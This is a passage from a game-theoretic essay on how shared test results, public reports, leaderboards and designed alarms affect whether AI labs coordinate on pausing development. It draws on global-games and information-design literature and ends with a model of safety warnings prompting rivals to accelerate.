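If club sharing reaches every lab, and every lab knows it is complete, it produces a public signal. In this model, it has the same effect as publication unless outside pressure changes the payoffs.

If labs share everything, they have no private signals left. Suppose five labs, each with a test of precision 4, pool their results into a single estimate of precision 20, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.22. If four labs pause, the fifth completes the pause by joining, so it joins if it is at least 60% sure that the danger is above 0, which requires a pooled estimate above 0.06. If the other four continue, a single lab makes up a fifth of the total, and its pause holds only if the danger is at least 0.8. By the same 60% standard, it continues unless the pooled estimate is above 0.86. For any estimate between 0.06 and 0.86, all five may pause or all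 five may continue.

Most clubs will be less complete than this. *Coordination with Local Information* (Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues, 2016) analyzes games in which only some players see the same signal. Each player sees one signal, and the gain from joining rises steadily with the share of others who join. When the model is adapted to labs, a lab's payoff from pausing is the share of other labs that pause, minus (1 − θ). As test errors become very small, the paper's formula gives the following ranges for five labs.

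| Which labs see the same result | Danger at which a pause and a race are both possible |
|---|---|
| **None** | None (single threshold at 0.5) |
| **Two, and three on their own** | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| **Three, and two on their own** | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| **Three in one club and two in another** | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| **Four, and one on its own** | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| **All five** | 0 to 1 |

Sharing a result between just two labs makes the outcome slightly less certain, because each can predict the other perfectly. But most of the effect comes from including nearly every lab. Leaving out one of the five labs removes two-fifths of the range, because the four that share the result can't be sure what the fifth has seen, and the fifth can't be sure about them.

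Labs do not have to share equally for more than one outcome to be possible. If lab A sends its results to lab B, but B does not share its own, B knows everything A knows and can predict what A will do. Unless B's own results are extreme, its best choice is to do the same as A. A knows this, so the two labs can settle on either outcome. Dahleh and colleagues prove that there are always several equilibria if the members of a group can be ranked so that each sees everything the one below it sees, and none of them shares a signal with anyone outside the group.

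Other arrangements involve a lot of sharing but still leave a single outcome. Suppose A and C each send their results to B but receive none in return. B sees all the results, but A and C can't predict each other, and as test errors become small, the threshold is the same as if nobody had shared. The same would be true if a lab or government agency collected everyone's results without passing them on. If a fourth lab sees exactly what C sees, there are several equilibria again, because those two labs can predict each other.

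In a ring of three labs, each lab sees two of three test results, and each pair of labs has one result in common. If the tests are noisy enough, there is still only one equilibrium, because each lab remains unsure about the other two labs.

Sharing may also be imprecise, as when a lab describes a result vaguely or a rival doubts that it has heard the whole story. Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues (2015), in *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing*, study players who each pass on their signals with some added error. They show that players can no longer just compare their best estimate of the state with a fixed cutoff. For example, two labs may both estimate the danger at 0.6, one because its own test was alarming and its rivals' reports were mild, the other because its own test was mild and its rivals' reports were alarming. The second lab has more reason to expect its rivals to pause.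 They also find that a more complicated cutoff, which treats a lab's own result and its rivals' reports separately, does give an equilibrium if the signals are noisy enough.

Vague sharing of this kind has much the same effect as better private tests. Each lab learns more about the danger, but no two labs end up with the same evidence. In the many-lab model, better private tests leave the threshold at 0.6 if there is no public report, and weaken the effect of a report if there is one. A club that exchanges summaries in separate conversations may therefore make its members better informed without making them more willing to pause. Morris and Shin give anecdotal evidence of a similar contrast in financial markets, where a conference call with hundreds of participants moves prices more than separate briefings with the same content.

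Members probably don't need to be certain who has seen what. Dahleh and colleagues show that, when at least two players see every signal, almost every equilibrium survives a small enough doubt about who received which signal. In Rubinstein's e-mail game, by contrast, a 1% chance of losing each message prevented coordination. However, Dahleh and colleagues assume that a lab's chance of missing a result does not depend on what the result was. A lab that passed on everything except its most worrying findings would break that assumption.

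### Share prices and leaderboards

Labs also see public information that nobody set out to publish, such as share prices, which combine what many investors know, and leaderboards, which rank the models of many labs. These aggregates can undo the usual effect of better private tests, because the aggregates improve when the tests do.

Angeletos and Werning add a financial market to the currency model. Before deciding whether to attack, the players trade an asset whose value depends on θ. Players with better private information trade on it more confidently, so the price follows θ more closely. Random trades by others keep the price from revealing θ completely. In their main example, the price error is proportional to the square of the error in private signals, so halving the private error cuts the price error to a quarter.

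Suppose the labs' private tests have precision β = 4 and a market price provides a public signal of precision α = 2. The ratio α/√β is then 1, and there is only one outcome. If every lab halves the error in its own test, β rises to 16. If the public signal were a report of fixed precision, the ratio would fall to 0.5. But the price becomes sixteen times as precise, with α = 32, so the ratio rises to 8, far above the limit of 2.51. When the price puts the danger between about 0.31 and 0.80, either a pause or a race is now possible.

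The result depends on how people trade. In another example from Angeletos and Werning, traders ignore risk but pay a cost that grows with the size of the trade, so they respond less strongly to better information. If the asset's value depends only on θ, there is once again a single outcome when private errors are small enough. Applying this to AI is also difficult because a lab's share price reflects much besides danger, and may rise on the same test result that alarms the safety team.

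The value of shares in AI labs would also depend on whether a pause happened. Angeletos and Werning find that the price of such an asset can settle at more than one level. Traders take a high price as a sign of what the players will do, which raises the asset's value and justifies the price. Even when there is only one possible outcome, less noise can make that outcome more sensitive to random trades. A pause might then fail because of random trades, and better private tests would make this more likely.

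A leaderboard is closer to another of their models, in which players see a noisy public measure of how many others are attacking. For labs, the measure would show how many are holding back. Its precision rises in proportion to the precision of private tests, because labs with better tests react more consistently to the danger. If α/√β starts at 1, halving the error in private tests raises it to 2, and halving the error again raises it to 4, which is past the limit. Each lab then has a single best response to any given leaderboard, but the leaderboard itself may show either general restraint or a general race. Grafenhofer and Kuhle found a similar effect when each player has a private view of the others' actions.

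Real leaderboards show what labs did some months ago, and some labs have to decide before the latest ranking appears. Angeletos and Werning model this by splitting players into early movers, who have only their private signals, and late movers, who also see a noisy measure of what the early movers did. Several equilibria are still possible if some players move late and the signals are accurate enough. The signals have to be more accurate when more players move early.

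## Theory: overreaction to public results, and when it does harm

A lab that decides against a full pause can still slow down a little, perhaps by delaying a release or moving some computing power to safety work. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) studied a game that fits this choice, though they had investors and central banks in mind. Each player wants their action to match both the true state of the world and the other players' actions. The second motive is based on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which entrants win by guessing which faces the others will pick.

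Let θ stand both for the danger and for the amount of slowing it warrants. Lab i slows by aᵢ, and its payoff is

−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

Lᵢ is the average squared distance between lab i's slowdown and those of the other labs, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over all labs. The weight a lab puts on matching the others is r, a number between 0 and 1. Unlike the game with a pause threshold, this one always has a single equilibrium, so a public report can change how much the labs slow down but can't create a situation where a pause and a race are both equilibria.

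### How much the labs rely on a report

A lab does best by slowing by (1 − r) times its estimate of the danger plus r times its estimate of the average slowdown. Suppose the other labs put weight w on the public report, y, and the rest on their own tests. Lab i then expects an average slowdown of wy + (1 − w)Eᵢ(θ), where Eᵢ(θ) is its own best estimate of the danger, so it chooses

aᵢ = rwy + (1 − rw)Eᵢ(θ)

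Its own test has a weight of β/(α + β) in that best estimate, and so a weight of (1 − rw)β/(α + β) in its slowdown. In equilibrium this must equal 1 − w, like everyone else's, which gives

w = α/(α + β(1 − r))

If labs weighted the report by its accuracy alone, its weight would be only α/(α + β). When r is 0.75, the report has a precision of 1, and private tests have a precision of 4, labs give the report a weight of 0.50, though its accuracy justifies only 0.20. This extra weight is what Morris and Shin mean by overreaction, and it does not require any lab to make a mistake.

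For example, suppose the report puts the danger at 2 and a lab's own test puts it at 1. The lab's best estimate is 1.2. But the other labs have also read the report, so the lab expects their estimates to average 1.36, and it expects them to expect an average of about 1.49. Each further round of expectations is closer to 2, because the report is the only evidence all the labs share. A lab that wants to match the others' pace has to take all these expectations into account, so it slows by 1.5.

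### When a weak report is worse than none

Added up over all the labs, the terms for staying in step cancel out, since one lab's gain is another's loss. What remains is the average squared distance between what labs do and what the danger warrants. In equilibrium this loss is

(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))²

The following values are for r = 0.75 and β = 4.

| Precision of the report | Weight labs give it | Weight its accuracy merits | Loss | Loss if labs used the accuracy weight |
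|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No report** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **0.5** | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| **2** | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| **3** | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

A report of precision 1 raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.3125, even though its information would have reduced the loss if labs had given it the right weight. A report of precision 2 leaves the loss at 0.25, and a more precise one lowers it. Morris and Shin conclude that when people are already well informed, an official body should stay silent unless it can be very precise.

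Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that economists had drawn the wrong lesson from this. A small improvement in a public report does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression peaks at one-eighth, when r = 0.75, and is zero or negative when r is one-half or less. So a small improvement can do harm only if the report is less than one-eighth as precise as each player's private information. Central banks put far more resources into forecasting than any single investor does, and Svensson thought it very unlikely that their forecasts were that much less precise.

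Svensson also compared publishing a report with having no public information, and found that publishing is better if α is above β(2r − 1), which is 2 in the example. Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but considered this second comparison more relevant to a decision about disclosure. They pointed out that the required precision is high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, for instance, a report has to be at least 90% as precise as private information. A report that is as precise as private information is always better than no report.

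Labs always have some public information, though, which lowers the precision a new report needs to reduce the loss. If they already share public evidence of precision 0.25, the loss is 0.32 before any new report, and a report reduces it if it brings total public precision above 0.875.

Nobody seems to have measured r for AI labs. But a lab's published test results should pass the hurdle whatever r is, provided they are as informative about the danger as its rivals' own tests. They may fall short if they mostly concern quirks of one model. The argument for silence applies better to vague hints that every lab hears but cannot evaluate, such as a leaked fragment or an executive's ominous public remark.

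Errors that labs share complicate this. Morris and colleagues give an example with two players and r = 0.5, which could describe two labs that partly rely on the same flawed benchmark. An agency has two readings of the danger, each with an error variance of 1. One contains the benchmark's flaw and the other is independent. Combining them halves the variance, but the loss is about 0.39 if the agency publishes the combined estimate and 0.35 if it publishes only the independent reading. Both are better than publishing nothing, which gives a loss of 0.50. If the flaw affects the agency's first reading half as strongly, which Svensson considers the more sensible case, the combined estimate is better, with a loss of 0.20. An outside evaluator can therefore help labs more by designing a new test than by repeating theirs, even if the new test is no more accurate.

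### When moving together is worth something

The case against weak reports depends on L̄, the term that makes coordination zero-sum. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, call it an ad hoc way of ensuring that coordination has no value to society. The term may fit competition for customers, because if a lab loses customers by slowing more than its rivals, the rivals gain them, and the public may not mind which lab has them. It fits a joint slowdown less well, because a lab that slows much less than the others can do damage by itself and give them a reason to speed up again.

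Without L̄, each lab behaves exactly as before, since no single lab can affect the average. But the loss now includes the cost of labs acting differently from one another, and the same report of precision 1 cuts the loss from 0.44 to 0.17. The labs give the report a weight of 0.50, but the best weight for them as a group would be 0.64, so by this standard they underreact to it.

Angeletos and Pavan generalize this by comparing how strongly players want to coordinate with the degree of coordination that would be best for society. If players would make the right choices with full information, a more precise public report can do harm only when they want to coordinate more than is best for society, and otherwise it always helps. In one of their examples, each firm's investment raises the return for all the others, and the ideal degree of coordination is twice the actual one.

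Labs might slow too little even if they knew the danger exactly, because much of the harm would fall on other people. In the investment example, firms also invest too little even with full information. Public information always helps there, because the shortfall is largest when investment is most worthwhile. The equivalent for labs would be a shortfall in slowing that grows with the danger. But Angeletos and Pavan also show that information can lower welfare when it concerns a gap between private and social returns. News about how much money a lab can take from its rivals by racing might be of this kind.

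More accurate private tests can also do harm when coordination is valuable. Angeletos and Pavan, in *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities* (2004), find that better private information can make investors harder to predict and their choices more varied. This happens only if the investors depend on each other strongly enough and public information is precise enough compared with private information.

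The same paper warns that when a pause is all-or-nothing, a precise report can leave both a pause and a race possible. Publicity is then best if players are likely to settle on the pause. If they are likely to settle on the race, a report just vague enough to leave a single possible outcome does better in simulations. So someone who expects labs to race whenever racing is an equilibrium has a reason to want less precise public reports, even though a pause would be valuable.

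### False alarms and false all-clears

A mistaken public report can push every lab in the same direction. Suppose the danger warrants a slowdown of 1, but a report of precision 1 puts it at 3. With r = 0.75 and private tests of precision 4, the labs slow by 2 on average, when accuracy weights would have led them to slow by 1.4. Suppose instead that the danger warrants a slowdown of 3 and the report puts it at 1. The labs' own tests average 3, so together they have the evidence they need, but they give those tests too little weight and again slow by only 2. Accuracy weights would have led them to slow by 2.6.

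Official statistics have caused false alarms before. Morris and Shin cite flawed British earnings data, which some blamed for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. They also report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly ones was moving financial markets too much.

A false all-clear about AI could be much worse than a false alarm, since labs can make up lost time but may not be able to undo a catastrophe. In this model, that difference does not affect whether the report is worth publishing. Errors in the two directions are equally likely, so if slowing too little does ten times as much harm as slowing too much, every loss in the table is 5.5 times as large, with or without the report, and the break-even precision is still 2. The result would change if labs responded to the greater harm, or if a report were more likely to err in one direction,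 as when a developer tests its own product.

It matters more whether the harm depends on the labs' average behavior or on the behavior of the least careful lab. With five labs and everything else unchanged, a report must reach the following precision to be better than no report.

| What the harm depends on | Precision the report needs |
|---|---|
| **How far the labs' average slowdown is from the right one** | 18 |
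| **How far each lab is from the right slowdown, averaged over labs** | 2 |
| **How far the least cautious lab is from the right slowdown** | 0.22 |

Errors in five private tests partly cancel out when averaged, but an error in a public report affects every lab. Morris and Shin note that overreaction therefore does more harm when a policymaker cares about the average. But the least cautious lab is usually one whose own test was misleadingly reassuring, and a public report brings it closer to the others. If the risk comes from whichever lab is furthest ahead, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, even a rough report is worth having. If the risk comes from the total amount of AI development, labs may do better to rely on their own tests until a very accurate report is available.

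### Telling only some labs

A report's publisher could limit who receives it instead of making it vaguer. *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2006) adds this option to Morris and Shin's model. It finds that a report should always be as precise as possible, but that the best share of players to inform is (α + β)/(3rβ), or everyone if this value is greater than one.

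With the usual numbers, the best share to receive the report is five-ninths. Recipients give it a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.50 because they know many others haven't seen it. The loss falls to 0.23, compared with 0.25 under silence and 0.31 under full publication. Everyone should receive the report once its precision reaches β(3r − 1), which is 5 here, well above the 2 at which full publication starts to beat silence.

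Cornand and Heinemann suggest that a central bank could limit its audience by giving speeches it does not publish or by briefing only a few journalists. They argue that no recipient would want everyone to have the information, because recipients would then lose their advantage in guessing what others will do. Those who did want to spread it further would have an incentive to distort it, so outsiders would have reason to doubt it. A lab told in confidence about a rival's alarming result might behave the same way.

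However, Cornand and Heinemann keep the assumption that coordination has no social value. If being out of step is itself harmful, informing five-ninths of the labs reduces the loss only from 0.44 to 0.36, while informing all of them reduces it to 0.17. Selective briefing is therefore a poor way to arrange a joint slowdown, because it creates a new difference between informed and uninformed labs.

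Even a result published to every lab affects them differently if some labs follow others. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2025) models players who each want to match particular others, and it counts failing to match as a real loss. In this model, public information helps overall when everyone has equally strong ties, but it can do harm when a small, close-knit core reacts strongly to a report and many outsiders have to follow.

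Suppose two leading labs each put a weight of 0.95 on matching the other, and a smaller lab puts 0.3 on matching one of them. Each lab's private tests are nine times as precise as the public report. The leaders give the report a weight of 0.69, though its accuracy alone would justify only 0.10. The smaller lab has to choose between following them and following the evidence, and ends up worse off than with no report. But the leaders gain so much from predicting each other that the group as a whole would lose only if there were about sixteen such followers. There are far fewer frontier labs than that, so this seems a minor objection to publishing. Overreaction may matter more for what small labs disclose, since Murayama shows that a player on the edge of the network may withhold its own findings to keep the core from overreacting to them.

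### Whether labs would test less

The accuracy of private tests, held fixed so far, depends on how much labs choose to spend on them. Morris and Shin warn that players who rely heavily on public information have less reason to pay for their own. If several labs ran fewer tests, they would be less likely to catch an error in the public report.

Whether this strengthens the case against publication depends partly on whether the money saved counts as a benefit. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) finds that, for one family of cost functions, public information is certain to help up to some value of r, which is above one-half if the savings count and below one-half if they don't. The savings are probably trivial compared with the danger from AI, so the lower limit seems more relevant. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) lets players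 choose freely what to learn as well as how much, and finds that public information can do harm at values of r below one-half even when the savings count.

A cautious policymaker may also have reason to publish if they do not know how costly private information is and want to do as well as possible in the worst case. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* shows that in the beauty contest, more precise public information always improves that worst case.

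## Theory: designing a test so that labs pause together

The reports considered so far contained a number with a random error, and their publisher could change only the size of the error or who received them. An evaluator or regulator can do more if it decides before the test what it will announce at each level of danger, and then keeps to that plan. Economists call this information design. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) describes a designer who chooses what players learn but cannot force them to act.

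### An alarm or a full score

In the many-lab model, a pause holds only if a share of at least 1 − θ of the labs join, and each lab joins only if it is at least 60% sure that the pause will hold. Without a public result, the threshold is 0.6. Suppose the labs' own tests have an error of 0.5 and an evaluator can measure the danger exactly.

The evaluator could publish the full score. If the score is 0.4, every lab knows that the pause needs 60% of them to take part. Each lab pauses if it expects the others to pause and continues if it doesn't, so a pause and a race are both equilibria at this score and at every other score between 0 and 1. If the labs can be trusted to settle on the pause, publishing works very well for the evaluator, because they pause at any score above 0. If each lab expects the others to continue, the evaluator can count on a pause only when the score is above 1, and would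 have done better to publish nothing.

Alternatively, the evaluator could announce only whether the danger is above 0.1. If this alarm sounds, a lab whose own reading is above 1.11 is at least 60% sure that the danger is above 1, where a pause holds whatever the others do, so it pauses. If the danger is above 0.76, enough labs have such readings for a pause to hold. Labs with readings above 0.83 can work this out, so they pause too, which lowers the threshold for a pause to hold from 0.76 to 0.64. The next round of reasoning lowers it to 0.58. Without the alarm, the threshold would have stopped falling at 0.6. The alarm lets every lab rule out a danger below 0.1, and the extra confidence keeps the threshold falling until all of them pause, whatever their own tests showed.

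A public score of 0.4 stops this reasoning at the first step, because every lab would know that the danger is below 1 and that no lab has a reason to pause alone.

The evaluator would like the alarm to work at low levels of danger too, but there is a limit.

| What the evaluator announces | Danger above which a pause is certain |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.6 |
| **The exact danger** | 1 |
| **Whether the danger is above 0.1** | 0.1 |
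| **Whether the danger is above 0.06** | 0.06 |
| **Whether the danger is above 0** | 0.51 |

An alarm that also sounds between 0 and 0.06 is slightly weaker evidence of danger, which is enough to stop the chain at 0.51. The lowest workable alarm level also depends on how accurate the labs' own tests are, because labs that already know roughly how large the danger is learn less from an alarm. If the tests' error is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the level must be at least 0.26, and if the error is 0.1, it must be at least 0.43.

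The same device works with only two labs. In that game, the cutoff without public information is 0.5. If the labs' tests have an error of 0.5, an alarm set at −0.38 makes both labs pause whenever it sounds.

### Planning for the worst case

Goldstein and Huang (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, study a policymaker who wants a regime to survive an attack. The policymaker commits in advance to abandon the regime whenever its fundamentals are below some threshold. When people see that the policymaker has not abandoned it, they think it is more likely to survive, so fewer of them attack, and the regime survives more often overall. For labs, the regime would be the pause. An organizer could promise to call off any proposed pause if the danger is below 0.1, and labs would treat a pause that was still on as evidence of danger.

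In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) ask whether a more elaborate public announcement could do better. Their designer assumes that players will settle on the outcome the designer likes least. The main application is a regulator who tests banks to prevent a run, and a bank's passing grade plays the same role as the alarm does for labs.

The designer provably loses nothing by removing all doubt about what other labs will do. The designer can take any disclosure plan and add one line stating whether a pause would hold if labs responded to the original plan in the worst way. If the answer is yes, labs can rule out every level of danger at which pausing would have been a mistake. Each lab is then at least as willing to pause as before at every step of the chain, so they all pause. If the answer is no, they all continue. The pause holds in the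 same cases as under the original plan, but no lab pauses alone or misses a pause that works.

The announcement should still leave labs uncertain about the danger. A lab that joins the pause must be unable to tell whether the others are joining because they would pause regardless or because they expect one another to pause. Inostroza and Pavan conclude that a good bank test should make the market's response easy to predict without creating a consensus about how sound the bank is.

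A pass-or-fail announcement is enough if it can't change which players are the most optimistic, and the normally distributed errors used here meet that condition. Otherwise, more detail may help. In one of the paper's examples, a pass leaves every player thinking there is a 50% chance that investing will succeed whatever the others do, but each needs a slightly higher chance to invest without relying on the others. The designer solves this by also announcing whether the bank's condition is middling or extreme. Either announcement makes one group of players confident enough to invest regardless of what the others do, and the other group follows.

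The best alarm may sound at some levels of danger and stay silent at higher ones. These gaps make it harder for players to work out the true level together, so the designer can bring about the good outcome in more cases. But a single threshold is best if the value of success rises quickly enough with the level of danger and players' beliefs meet some conditions. That case seems more relevant to AI, since a pause is worth more when the danger is greater. An evaluator would also find it hard to defend staying silent about the more dangerous of two models.

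### Telling labs different things

A designer who can send private messages can do better. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) shows what a designer can guarantee when a finite number of players choose the worst equilibrium for the designer. In its main example, two firms decide whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. A firm that invests gains 9 if the project is good, and another 3 if both firms invest.

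The designer always encourages investment when the project is good, and would like to encourage it as often as possible when the project is bad. But encouraging investment in bad projects more often makes the encouragement less convincing.

| What the designer assumes and can do | How sure firms must be that the project is good | How often both invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms choose the better equilibrium, public message** | 5/9 | 90% |
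| **Firms choose the worse equilibrium, private messages** | 2/3 | 75% |
| **Firms choose the worse equilibrium, public message** | 7/9 | 64% |

Under the equivalent standards in the two-lab game, labs that hear an alarm must estimate the danger, on average, at −1, 0.5 or 2.

To reach the middle standard, the designer sends each lab a number. One lab gets a number drawn at random and the other gets the next number up, and neither knows whether its number is the lower or the higher. In a small share of the serious cases, the designer sends both labs a 1 instead. Because any particular number is otherwise rare, a lab with a 1 is almost certain that the danger is serious, so it pauses. A lab with a 2 knows that its rival probably has a 1 or a 3, so the chance that the rival will pause is about even, which is enough for the lab to pause too. The same reasoning applies to a 3, a 4 and so on. This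 chain of reasoning leads both labs to pause, whereas a similar chain in Rubinstein's e-mail game led both to race.

In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, Li, Song and Zhao (2022) find a related plan for protecting a regime, in which some players learn the regime's true strength and others receive a slightly higher figure. This always works better than a public signal. In an earlier version of their paper, Inostroza and Pavan (2019) call the approach "dividing-and-conquering" the market.

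An evaluator probably could not do this to AI labs. Labs in the same club could compare messages, and they might not believe an evaluator again if they knew it gave them different figures. Morris and colleagues show that a designer who has to allow for players sharing their signals in the most damaging way can do no better than with a public signal.

A public alarm would then have to meet the strictest of the three standards, though assuming the worst equilibrium may be too pessimistic. *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* (Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) takes a middle position, assuming that two players choose the better outcome if it is risk-dominant. On that assumption, a public alarm in the two-lab game needs to put the danger at only 0.5 on average.

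### When the designer cannot commit

These plans work only if the designer keeps to them after learning the danger. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a policymaker who is free to choose a policy after learning how strong the regime is. The policymaker can pay to make attacking the regime more expensive, as when a central bank raises interest rates to defend a currency. The game has many equilibria because the policymaker's choice is a signal, whereas it would have only one if the policy were fixed in advance.

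In the many-lab model, suppose a regulator knows the danger, θ, and values a successful pause at θ minus the share of labs that continue. It can penalize labs that continue, but doing so lowers its own payoff by 0.3. In one equilibrium, labs ignore the penalty, so the regulator never imposes it, and a pause holds only when the danger is above 0.6. In another, all labs pause once they see the penalty. The regulator then imposes it when the danger is between 0.3 and 0.98, and a pause holds at any danger above 0.3. Below 0.3, the regulator would lose more by imposing the penalty than it would gain from the pause. Above 0.98, so few labs would continue without the penalty that the regulator doesn't need to impose it.

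Labs can therefore infer from the penalty that the danger is in the middle range, where either outcome is possible, and how they react depends on what they expect of each other. They might equally wait for a penalty that costs the regulator more, up to 0.6, before they all comply. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the regulator has to do whatever the labs have come to expect. The problem remains even if labs see the policy only imperfectly.

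An evaluator that chooses when to raise an alarm, or a lab that decides alone whether to warn its rivals, may face the same problem. Labs receiving the warning would ask why it came now and what the sender hoped to achieve. They would have less to interpret if the alarm were tied to a published threshold.

Commitment may be less important if the designer can release information more than once. In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) consider a designer who stays silent while players do what it wants and releases inconclusive public evidence only if they begin to lose confidence. The designer has an incentive to follow this policy at every stage, so it doesn't need to commit in advance. An evaluator might similarly hold some tests in reserve and publish them if labs began to move away from a pause.

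### Thresholds, safety cases and trust

Many AI developers have policies that name capability thresholds beyond which they would consider a model too risky to train further or release. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) point out in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that these policies are voluntary and that breaking them has no explicit consequences. The policies also differ from the alarm in the theory because each lab sets its own threshold, runs its own test and promises only to restrain itself. An agreement under which one failed evaluation stopped every lab would be closer to that alarm.

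A published safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a new system is safe to deploy, is more like a full score than a bare verdict. The theory gives a reason to prefer a bare verdict, since the details might show labs that the danger is real but too small for any of them to pause alone. However, labs can't check a bare verdict. An evaluator could publish only the verdict and show the evidence to auditors, but labs would then have to trust the auditors.

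*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* uses a central bank and a firm to illustrate how a less credible sender persuades less, because its audience stops taking its messages at face value. Even slight distrust can badly weaken an alarm set close to the limit. Suppose labs think there is a 10% chance that the evaluator would sound the alarm regardless of the danger. An alarm set at 0.1 then guarantees a pause only when the danger is above 0.43. But an alarm set at 0.15 guarantees a pause whenever the danger is above 0.15, so an evaluator that labs only mostly trust can still be useful.

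Tests may also miss real dangers. Bova and colleagues model an evaluation as a search for the most dangerous thing a system can do, so it can underestimate the danger but not overestimate it. If tests detect danger at a rate of 2 per unit, they have a 63% chance of detecting that a system is 0.5 above the line. Labs could still trust a warning, but the absence of one would be weak evidence of safety. If labs took that absence to mean a system was safe, they might race at a danger of 0.7, where their own tests would have led them to pause.

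It is unclear who could make a credible commitment. A lab has a stake in the result, and an independent evaluator depends on labs for access to their models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities, with controls that tighten automatically when an evaluation crosses a threshold declared in advance. The proposal also ties its basic requirements to slower-moving measures, partly because developers can game a system that relies only on sharp thresholds. For the United States, Mehta suggests the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but notes that neither has the authority to require incident reports or enforce a response, so the scheme would have to start as a voluntary pilot.

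Even a trusted agency would have to know how confident labs need to be before they pause. If it assumes 60% and sets the alarm at 0.06, but they actually need 70%, the alarm guarantees a pause only above 0.66, barely better than the 0.7 threshold with no alarm. An alarm set at 0.22 would work whether labs need 60% or 70%. An agency that is unsure what labs need should set the alarm higher than the theory's optimum, even though it will lose some pauses at lower levels of danger.

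## Theory: when a lab's warning speeds up its rival

In the models described so far, a test result gives information only about the danger. But a real warning also gives rivals some evidence of the sender's progress, and a rival may respond by speeding up its own research, a reaction called pursuit. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes how the threat of pursuit changes what labs disclose, using Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview as its motivating case.

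### A warning with two audiences

Ding's model has two labs. The first has finished a safety evaluation and knows whether it found verifiable evidence of a hazard. It also knows whether its own research is at an advanced stage, and how much work it would take to have a report validated by outsiders and to remove details that attackers could use. It can publish a warning only if it found evidence of a hazard, and even then it can choose to stay silent.

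A warning proves that the hazard exists but gives no direct information about the lab's progress. It prompts defenders to act, for example by patching vulnerable software. The second lab also sees the warning and decides whether to keep to its planned pace or accelerate, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

In Ding's worked example, the evaluation finds a hazard 20% of the time. The lab is 70% likely to be advanced if it has found a hazard and 10% likely if it hasn't. A rival that accelerates gains 10 if the first lab is advanced, because there is then a contested market to win, and nothing otherwise. Either way, the rival loses 3 by accelerating, or 6 if there is a hazard, because a rushed project is then more likely to cause an accident that would also hurt the rival.

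Without news, the rival thinks the first lab is 22% likely to be advanced, and would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating. After a warning, it gains by accelerating if it thinks that chance is above 60%. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up with an advanced lab. If it could not, news of the lead would instead discourage it from accelerating.

### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

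Publishing is worth b to the first lab before any losses, counting both the benefit of better defenses and any outside reward, such as a subsidy. Pursuit by the rival lowers the lab's payoff by 3 if the lab is advanced and by 1 if it isn't, because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead to lose. Reporting also lowers the payoff by an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12.

Suppose b is 4. If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced labs and other labs would both warn whenever reporting cost less than 4, which is a third of the time. Advanced labs would then send 70% of the warnings, and the rival would want to accelerate. But if the rival always accelerated after a warning, advanced labs would warn only when reporting cost less than 1, and other labs when it cost less than 3. Advanced labs would then send only 44% of the warnings, too few to make accelerating worthwhile.

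In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 60.6% of warnings. Among labs that find a hazard, 18.2% of the advanced ones and 28.3% of the others warn. A warning is then exactly 60% likely to come from an advanced lab, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and not.

Executives don't make such decisions at random, and the model doesn't have to assume that they do. In an extension, the rival's cost of accelerating depends on things the first lab can't see, such as the rival's spare computing power. Some rivals would then accelerate after a warning and others wouldn't, and the first lab doesn't know which kind it faces.

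For the general result, let q be the chance that a lab with a hazard is advanced, and u the belief at which the rival is indifferent, here 0.7 and 0.6. Pursuit costs an advanced lab K₁ and another lab K₀. If q is no greater than u, warnings never lead to pursuit. If q is greater than u, the rival accelerates with probability b/b†, or always once b reaches b†, where

b† = K₁ + (K₁ − K₀)(1 − q)u/(q − u)

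In the example, b† is 6.6. The share of warnings that lead to pursuit depends heavily on q, which reflects how closely danger and progress go together. With b still at 4, that share is 0% if q is 0.6, 61% if q is 0.7, and 95% if q is 0.8. Anthropic attributed its model's hacking skill to general strength in coding and reasoning, which suggests that q is high for hazards of that kind.

### Larger rewards, more warnings and more pursuit

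A larger reward leads more labs to warn. The effect is proportionally greater among advanced labs, because the threat of pursuit had kept more of them silent. If the rival kept accelerating just as often, the share of warnings from advanced labs would rise above 60%, and the rival would do better to accelerate after every warning. It therefore accelerates more often, which deters some advanced labs from warning and brings their share back to 60%.

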